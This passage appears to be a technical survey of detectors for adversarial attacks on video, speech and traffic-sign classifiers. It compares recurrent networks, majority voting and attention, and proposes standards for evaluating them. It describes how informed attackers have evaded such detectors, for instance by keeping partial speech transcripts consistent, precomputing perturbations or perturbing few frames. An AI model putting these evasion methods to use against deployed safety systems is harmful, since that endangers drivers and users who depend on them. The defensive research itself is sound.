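Having to evade detection on every frame hinders an attacker less than it would if frames were independent, because a perturbation that works on one frame is likely to work on the next. If frames were independent and each altered frame had a 99% chance of escaping detection, a hundred of them, or five seconds of video at 20 frames a second, would all escape only 37% of the time. Each extra frame also gives the attacker many thousands more pixel values to adjust, while adding only one condition on the detector's score.

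Evidence on how perturbations act over time comes from attacks on video classifiers. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked networks that name the action in a clip, such as bench pressing. A convolutional network processes each of 40 frames, and a recurrent network combines the results. Wei and colleagues altered only the first few frames and left the rest clean. The changes below are average amounts per pixel, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255:

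| Frames altered | Videos misclassified | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The network's memory carried the disturbance into unaltered frames, although the effect could fade. In one example, the last four frames were labeled correctly again. Longer memory made the networks easier to fool. With half the frames altered, the attack succeeded on 100% of videos for an LSTM or a GRU, 95.2% for a simple RNN, and 87.3% for a network that only averages over the frames.

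The networks in this experiment were attacked but were not used as detectors, so the results only suggest what might happen to a detector. An LSTM that retains information about a suspicious frame for a long time may also retain information from an early frame designed to make later ones look harmless. But the attacker also has to avoid leaving any trace that the LSTM would retain. Further tests would be needed to show which effect is stronger.

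The second premise, that future frames are unknown, holds for a live camera but not for an uploaded video or a speech recording, which the attacker has in full. Even with a live camera, the attacker may not need to know what comes next. Wei and colleagues computed a single perturbation on training videos and added it to unseen test videos, and it fooled the classifier on 95.2% of them. A printed pattern works on the same principle. *FlyTrap*'s umbrella pattern, when optimised for plausible motion, got past PercepGuard's LSTM almost every time in recorded videos.

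Computing time is an obstacle for an attacker who fits a perturbation to each frame as it arrives. At 20 frames a second, the next frame arrives after 0.05 seconds. One optimisation step took Wei and colleagues 0.095 seconds for one frame and 2.85 seconds for 40 frames, and an attack takes many steps. Faster hardware would help, but the attacker can avoid the problem by preparing a perturbation in advance.

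A defense that relies on time works best against an attacker who must respond to a live scene and cannot prepare. Even then, the attacker may need to alter only a few frames, as in Sahu and colleagues' driving tests.

### The speech check that time did not save

Speech offers a direct test of whether checking consistency over time can resist an attacker who knows the detector. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) have the recogniser transcribe the first part of a recording on its own, then compare the result with the same part of the full transcript. For ordinary speech the two should nearly agree. An attack optimised for the whole recording may fail when the recording is cut, which would make the transcripts differ.

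The check had AUCs of 0.930 and 0.936 on two English speech datasets. Yang and colleagues also built attacks that took the check into account and reported that it resisted them. They suggested that the approach could extend to video.

Two years later, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, made attacks that preserved more of the original sound's structure over time. In one example, the recogniser heard the full recording as a request to delete the last transaction record, and the first half alone as "please delete the last". The two agree, so the check finds nothing wrong. The AUCs depend on where the defender cuts the recording and how the transcripts are compared:

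| Part transcribed alone | Word errors: earlier attack | Word errors: new attack | Matching beginning: earlier attack | Matching beginning: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.930 | 0.524 | 0.806 | 0.609 |
| 2/3 | 0.930 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.885 |
| 3/4 | 0.933 | 0.573 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| 4/5 | 0.955 | 0.575 | 0.880 | 0.772 |
| 5/6 | 0.941 | 0.755 | 0.858 | 0.766 |

At a cut of one half, counting word errors detects the new attack barely better than guessing. But at two thirds, measuring how far the transcripts match from the beginning detects the new attack better than the old one. Some of the difference may come from the recogniser. The 0.930 for the old attack matches the figure Yang and colleagues published for a different recogniser, so Zhang and colleagues may have taken the older results from that work.

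Zhang and colleagues did not include the check in their objective, which may explain why the evasion was incomplete. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes another attack that accounted for different cut points and got past the check with minimal added noise. Liu and Ditzler (2020) also attacked the temporal dependency it tests, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, and the check is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. The check's early success seems to have depended on attackers having no reason to keep their recordings consistent.

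The attack by Zhang and colleagues usually took 3 to 15 minutes per recording, roughly 40 to 200 times the average recording length of 4.3 seconds in their collection. That is far too slow for a live conversation, but an attacker could still prepare a file in advance.

An attacker who knows the detector can still need much more noise to fool a speech recognizer. When Pizarro and colleagues attacked their own detector, the recognizer transcribed the false sentences almost perfectly, but the ratio of speech to noise fell from between 15 and 32 decibels for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack to between −12 and 4 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise is as strong as the speech, so a listener would probably notice it. This protection is substantial, but the evidence comes from one team's attack on its own detector, and a better attack might need less noise.

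### Training the detector on attacks against itself

If informed attackers can defeat a detector, its developers can train it on their attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call their version RADAR. The classifier stays as it is. In each round, the developers attack the classifier and the current detector together, label the results "adversarial", and update the detector's weights $\phi$:

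$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big(J_f(x+\delta, y) + J_g(x+\delta, \text{adversarial})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $J_f$ is the classifier's loss. The detector's loss, $J_g$, is large when the detector mistakes an adversarial image for a clean one. The attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and training then reduces that damage.

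Lapid and colleagues tested six convolutional detectors on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and on 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The budget was 16/255 and the attacks ran for 100 steps. These are averages over the six detectors, using the informed attack from Carlini and colleagues:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary PGD, before | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
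| AUC, informed attack, before | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC, informed attack, after | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Informed attacks that succeeded, before | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Informed attacks that succeeded, after | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates assume a threshold that gives 5% false alarms. An AUC of 0.00 means that the detector rated practically every attacked image less suspicious than any clean one. The detectors in the first two rows had been perfect against ordinary PGD, a particularly clear example of an upper bound that gives little indication of performance against an informed attacker.

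The improvement is impressive, but one result suggests that the attack was too weak. Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, up to 17% of attacks succeeded across the range of budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the budget grows. If the same detectors were tested at every budget, the attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked, and some of the success rates at 16/255 are too low. The step size of 0.03, almost half of that budget, may have been too large.

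Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps. They interpreted this as resilience, but the same thing would happen if the attack had merely got stuck. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend trying several optimisation methods, and warn that training on a weak attack doesn't protect against a strong one. One of the thirteen defences they circumvented, asymmetrical adversarial training, was an earlier form of training on attacks.

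Lapid and colleagues call a 5% false alarm rate acceptable, but it would be far too high for a camera that checks every frame.

None of the recurrent detectors for layers, attributions or motion was trained against informed attacks, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a recurrent detector this way elsewhere. Nothing in the method rules it out, but it would take a lot of computation. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes because generating attacks during training was slow. For a ten-frame window, a 100-step attack would need about 1,000 passes through the classifier to produce one training example.

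### Attacks and budgets outside the training data

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector can still use an attack that was absent from its training data. Detectors have had mixed results against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors trained on untargeted attacks on handwritten digits also caught targeted ones. But the face detector of Massoli and colleagues performed close to chance on a new untargeted attack, at least with the distance measure that had worked best before.

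A larger budget can make attacks easier or harder to detect, so a test at a single budget would miss one of these effects. If the attacker doesn't know about the detector, a larger budget makes the attack more conspicuous, and Wang and colleagues' spacecraft detector missed mainly the weakest attacks. An informed attacker can use the larger budget to avoid detection more easily. In a comparison by Lapid and colleagues, an earlier detector called DLA withstood 62.6% of informed attacks at a budget of 0.01 but none at 8/255, a budget about three times as large.

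Most of the RADAR detectors transferred well between classifiers, with an AUC of at least 0.99 when the attack targeted a classifier they had not been trained with. This helps an operator who replaces the classifier, but the tests did not vary the attack or the way its budget was measured. An attack that uses a sticker or a projector is not limited to small changes per pixel. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists poor transfer between such settings as a known weakness of adversarial training, though it refers to defences in general rather than to detectors.

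Recurrent detectors also need to be tested on attacks with different timing. A detector trained on windows in which every frame is attacked might miss an attack on every third frame, as the toy memory with a fixed gate did. It might also miss an attack that starts so gradually that neighbouring frames don't differ much.

### What a credible evaluation would report

- The detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1% or lower, preferably with the full ROC curve, and the number of false alarms per hour on ordinary sequences.
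- Results against a strong iterative attack that ignores the detector, with failed attacks counted separately.
- Results against adaptive attacks on the classifier, the signal and the detector together, using several optimisation methods and counting the most successful attack on each input.
- Evidence that the attack works properly. Its success should not fall as the budget grows, and it should approach 100% when the budget is very large.
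- Results against an attacker who has only a similar detector, trained on separate data.
- Results for attacks, budgets and timings that were absent from training, including perturbations computed in advance.
- The cost of evasion, measured by how much larger the change to the input has to be and how long the attack takes to prepare.
- Results on more than one dataset, with code that outsiders can attack. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 came without code, whereas the developers of all thirteen defences from the 2020 study published theirs or supplied it on request.

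## Is a recurrent network better than other ways of combining frames?

There seems to be no fair comparison of recurrent networks with other ways of combining frames to detect attacks on perception classifiers. The simplest alternative is a majority vote, in which a detector judges each frame separately and the system raises an alarm if most recent frames look adversarial. Voting improved detection in tests on traffic signs, but much less than it would have if errors in different frames had been independent. A newer alternative, an attention-based network, made no errors in simulation, but its developers did not compare it with a recurrent network.

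### Testing a frame by altering it

A vote needs a detector for single frames. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, built one that needs neither a second network nor the classifier's inner layers. It runs the classifier twice, once on the image as it arrives and once after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. A nominal image should get nearly the same probabilities both times. Many adversarial perturbations depend on fine detail, so compression tends to disturb them and shift the probabilities. If $g(x)$ stands for the probabilities before compression and $g(x')$ for those after it, the score is the smaller of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

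$$J = \min\big(D_{KL}(g(x)\,\|\,g(x')),\; D_{KL}(g(x')\,\|\,g(x))\big)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.95 and "stop" 0.05. If compression changes these to 0.50 and 0.50, the divergences are 0.49 and 0.83, so the score is 0.49. If it changes them only to 0.90 and 0.10, the score is 0.02. A threshold of 0.43 would flag the first image and pass the second.

With one compression setting for all datasets, the AUC on ImageNet ranged from 0.86 to 0.998 across FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. FGSM on handwritten digits was much harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.76. PGD, as Kantaros and colleagues write it, takes steps as large as the total perturbation allowed. The same coarse setting made the 2018 layer detector's results hard to interpret.

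Kantaros and colleagues accept that an attacker could add $J$ to the attack's objective and suggest choosing the compression setting at random for each image. In a preliminary test, an attacker who was wrong about $J$ lowered the AUC by only 2% to 5%. A better attacker would average over the possible settings instead of guessing one.

### When a vote helps

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a detector for video, VisionGuard\*. The attacker puts black and white stickers on a traffic sign, so the detector changes the brightness of each frame instead of compressing it. It then takes a majority vote over a sliding window of the most recent decisions.

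Kaur and colleagues prove that voting improves on a single decision if the detector's errors are independent, if it judges each frame correctly with a probability $p$ above 0.5, and if the number of frames $L$ satisfies

$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

For $p = 0.8$ this means at least 13 frames, and for $p = 0.6$ at least 81. (The paper's illustration of the formula gives about half these lengths.) The bound is cautious. With independent errors, three frames are enough to raise an accuracy of 80% to 90%, and nine raise it to 98%:

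$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{\,9-k} = 0.98$$

If all nine frames are right or wrong together, accuracy stays at 80%, because the nine votes amount to one. In an intermediate case, if the frames fall into three groups of three and the frames within each group always agree, the vote is right 90% of the time, as with three independent frames. Nine frames at 30 a second cover less than a third of a second, so neighbouring frames will usually share their lighting, angle and background, and therefore their errors.

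Voting also makes a bad detector worse. If each independent decision is right 34% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 16% of the time.

### Voting on traffic signs

Kaur and colleagues filmed clean and stickered signs with a smartphone at 30 frames a second, starting about 15 metres away and moving closer. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average. The stickers worked well, leaving one traffic-sign classifier right on only 0.5% to 22% of the attacked frames, depending on the sign. These are the shares of frames that the detector judged correctly with that classifier:

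| Sign | No vote | Vote over 30 past frames | Vote over all past frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, clean | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Speed limit, clean | 85.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Yield, clean | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, attacked | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit, attacked | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Yield, attacked | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

A 30-frame vote takes almost no effort, and averaged over the three signs, it cut the false alarm rate from 11.5% to 4.6% and raised the detection rate from 93% to 96%.

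The errors on the clean stop sign were far from independent. If each frame had an independent 12.6% chance of a false alarm, a 30-frame vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but it was wrong 9.6% of the time. So most of the errors must have come in long runs, perhaps from one or two videos with difficult lighting.

A longer window was not always better either. For the attacked yield sign, voting over all past frames did worse than not voting, possibly because the vote always includes the earliest frames, in which the sign is small.

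Kaur and colleagues also applied the vote to two other single-frame detectors. One, which filters out noise, was right on 34% of frames showing attacked speed limit signs. Voting over all past frames lowered this to 11%, as expected when most of the votes are wrong. With a second classifier, voting raised the same detector's accuracy on attacked stop signs from 86% to 98%, slightly above VisionGuard\*. The choice of single-frame detector therefore mattered more than the vote.

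Majority voting across frames suits sticker attacks because the stickers are present in every frame. The sparsest driving attack altered only one frame in eleven, so even a perfect single-frame detector would label the other ten "clean", and the majority result would always be "clean".

### What a recurrent network could add

A vote gives the same answer whatever the order of the frames. Consider two windows with the same six scores, where a single-frame detector flags any score above 0.45:

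| Window | Scores | Flags | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 2 of 6 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 2 of 6 | 0.34 |

A majority vote would not raise an alarm for either window. Window A might show an attack growing stronger as the car approaches a stickered sign, while window B might show ordinary flicker. A recurrent network can learn to distinguish them by the direction and rate of change.

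A recurrent network can also learn how errors are correlated across frames. Five flags in a row during a burst of glare may be no better evidence of an attack than one flag, while five flags at regular intervals may be strong evidence. A vote treats the two cases the same. A gated network could learn from recordings of such bursts to give less weight to each additional flag in an unbroken run.

Some of this is possible without a recurrent network. Kaur and colleagues suggest weighting frames by importance, such as by giving more weight to those taken close to the sign. Averaging the scores would distinguish a frame at 0.44 from one at 0.01, which a vote counts as equally clean. The Ljung–Box test on query scores uses their order, and only its threshold needs training. A recurrent detector should have to beat these methods as well as the plain vote.

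### Attention across cameras and frames

In an attention-based network, each item in a set draws on the others in proportion to how relevant they are. Learned weights turn the features of item $i$ into three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each with $d$ numbers. The output for item $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

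If a frame's match with itself scores 2 and its match with the previous frame scores 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network can compare any two frames directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information from the earlier frame through every state in between.

Sahu and colleagues use attention twice in the driving detector described at the start. A small convolutional network turns each camera image into 64 numbers. One transformer block compares the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the current time step with the previous one. A final layer turns the two comparisons into a label.

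The training set contained 11,210 pairs of time steps from one simulated route, and the test set 4,450 pairs from another. The pairs included transitions from clean to attacked images and back, which the drone's training data may have lacked. Sahu and colleagues compared their detector with three others:

| Detector | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA (two versions) | 40% | 99–100% |
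| Focus measure | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| CyberDet | 98.1% | 2.5% |
| Sahu and colleagues | 100% | 0% |

Kernel PCA flags images that differ from the benign ones, the focus measure flags blurry images, and CyberDet is a convolutional network. None of these methods is recurrent. The new detector is smaller and faster than CyberDet, with 1.1 million weights compared with 23.5 million, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card instead of 0.26.

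A perfect score also makes the test a poor way to compare designs, since an LSTM could at best match it. All three attacks had appeared in training, and the blur attack was so obvious that every detector in the table caught every instance. Although there were no false alarms on 1,780 benign pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or two to three false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

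The result also provides little evidence about longer sequences. Sahu and colleagues found that two time steps worked well and stopped there to save computation. With only two steps, a recurrent network has very little history to use. Comparing cameras may also have contributed more than comparing frames over time, but the results above do not separate the two effects. Sahu and colleagues list other network architectures as future work.

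### Cost per frame

The following estimates assume 64 numbers per frame, networks of equal width and a window of ten frames. They leave out biases and the final layer. The transformer layer has the usual design and stores its results for earlier frames.

| Method | Trained weights | Multiplications per new frame | Stored between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 10 flags |
| Simple RNN | 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 numbers |
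| GRU | 24,576 | about 25,000 | 64 numbers |
| LSTM | 32,768 | about 33,000 | 128 numbers |
| Transformer layer | 49,152 | about 50,000 | 1,280 numbers |

The recurrent networks need the same amount of storage however far back their memory reaches, while a transformer's storage grows with the window. A recurrent detector loses part of its advantage if it restarts from an empty state for every overlapping window, because it must then process all ten frames in the window each time a new frame arrives.

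For windows this short, combining the results takes far less time than producing the signal. VisionGuard\* took 0.018 seconds to test one traffic-sign image and about 0.00001 seconds to count the votes. On larger ImageNet images, the compression test took 0.08 seconds, which is too long for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second, whatever method combines the results.

The methods differ more seriously in the training data they need. Voting requires no training, though Kaur and colleagues still needed clean and attacked signs to set the single-frame threshold. Recurrent and attention-based detectors both need labelled sequences. Attention does not account for order by itself, so Sahu and colleagues add a code for each item's position, and the network has to learn what the positions mean. A recurrent network processes frames in order by design, which might let it learn from fewer recordings.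 This is a guess, because no study discussed here measures how detection improves with the number of training sequences.

### Comparisons from other fields

No published study seems to compare a simple RNN, a GRU and an LSTM as detectors of attacks on the same perception classifier. The nearest comparison is in *FortuneTeller*, which detects attacks on a computer's processor. Its LSTM had an AUC of 0.984 and its GRU 0.913, partly because the GRU always flagged certain harmless programs. The GRU did worst on web server software, whose readings fluctuate a lot. This is weak evidence for preferring an LSTM for video, because it comes from a single task in which the networks predict the next reading.

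The comparisons within perception do not test whether a recurrent network is better than other ways of combining frames. Carrara and colleagues compared an LSTM with a feed-forward network on layers rather than frames, and the three drone detectors of Hickling and colleagues used different input signals.

Research on forged video suggests that the network processing each frame can matter more than the one combining the frames. *Spatiality-Frequency Domain Video Forgery Detection System* (2026) reports accuracies of 77.6% for one LSTM detector, 91.7% for another with a stronger convolutional network in front of its LSTM, and 89.8% for a transformer-based detector. The two LSTM detectors differed by 14.1 percentage points, while the better one was 1.9 points ahead of the transformer.

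Recurrent detectors may also be easier to disrupt. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) tested detectors of faked faces after suppressing particular frequencies in how the videos change over time. The AUC fell by up to 41.2% for the three recurrent detectors, 36.8% for the three convolutional ones and 30.6% for the three transformers. With so few detectors of each type, the ranking could easily change. The recurrent detectors probably did worst because they relied on artefacts in narrow frequency bands, and an attacker who can smooth a perturbation over time might exploit the same weakness.

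Network type may be the wrong thing to compare. *VCR-Bench* (2026) concludes that robustness depends more on how a network combines evidence across frames than on whether it is convolutional or a transformer, though it attacks video classifiers rather than detectors.

### A test with the frames shuffled

A controlled experiment would give every method the same recorded signals, such as the classifier's probabilities and the VisionGuard score for each frame. The methods should include a vote, an average, a feed-forward network that reads the whole window, a simple RNN, a GRU, an LSTM and a small transformer. The networks should have similar numbers of weights, and the researchers should train each one several times from different random starts, since small differences may be due to luck. They should split the data by scene and compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

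To measure what frame order contributes, the researchers would then shuffle the frames within every window, nominal and adversarial, and retrain the networks. Shuffling only the test windows would be misleading, since a network trained on ordered frames might fail on shuffled ones just because they differ from its training data, even if order had never helped it recognise an attack.

Suppose that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the vote catches 80% of attacks, the LSTM 90%, and the LSTM retrained on shuffled frames 88%. Frame order would then account for only 2 points of the LSTM's 10-point advantage. The other 8 would come from using the scores better than a vote does, which a feed-forward network might do equally well.

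Some signals, such as the difference between a frame and the one before it, already contain information about time. Shuffling the frames after computing these differences measures what the recurrent network adds, while shuffling them before measures the value of time order as a whole.

The attacks should also differ in timing. If a sticker is visible in every frame, using the order of the frames may add little to a good average over them. A recurrent network could improve more on averaging when the attack alters one frame in eleven, as long as the network's memory or window spans several of the altered frames.
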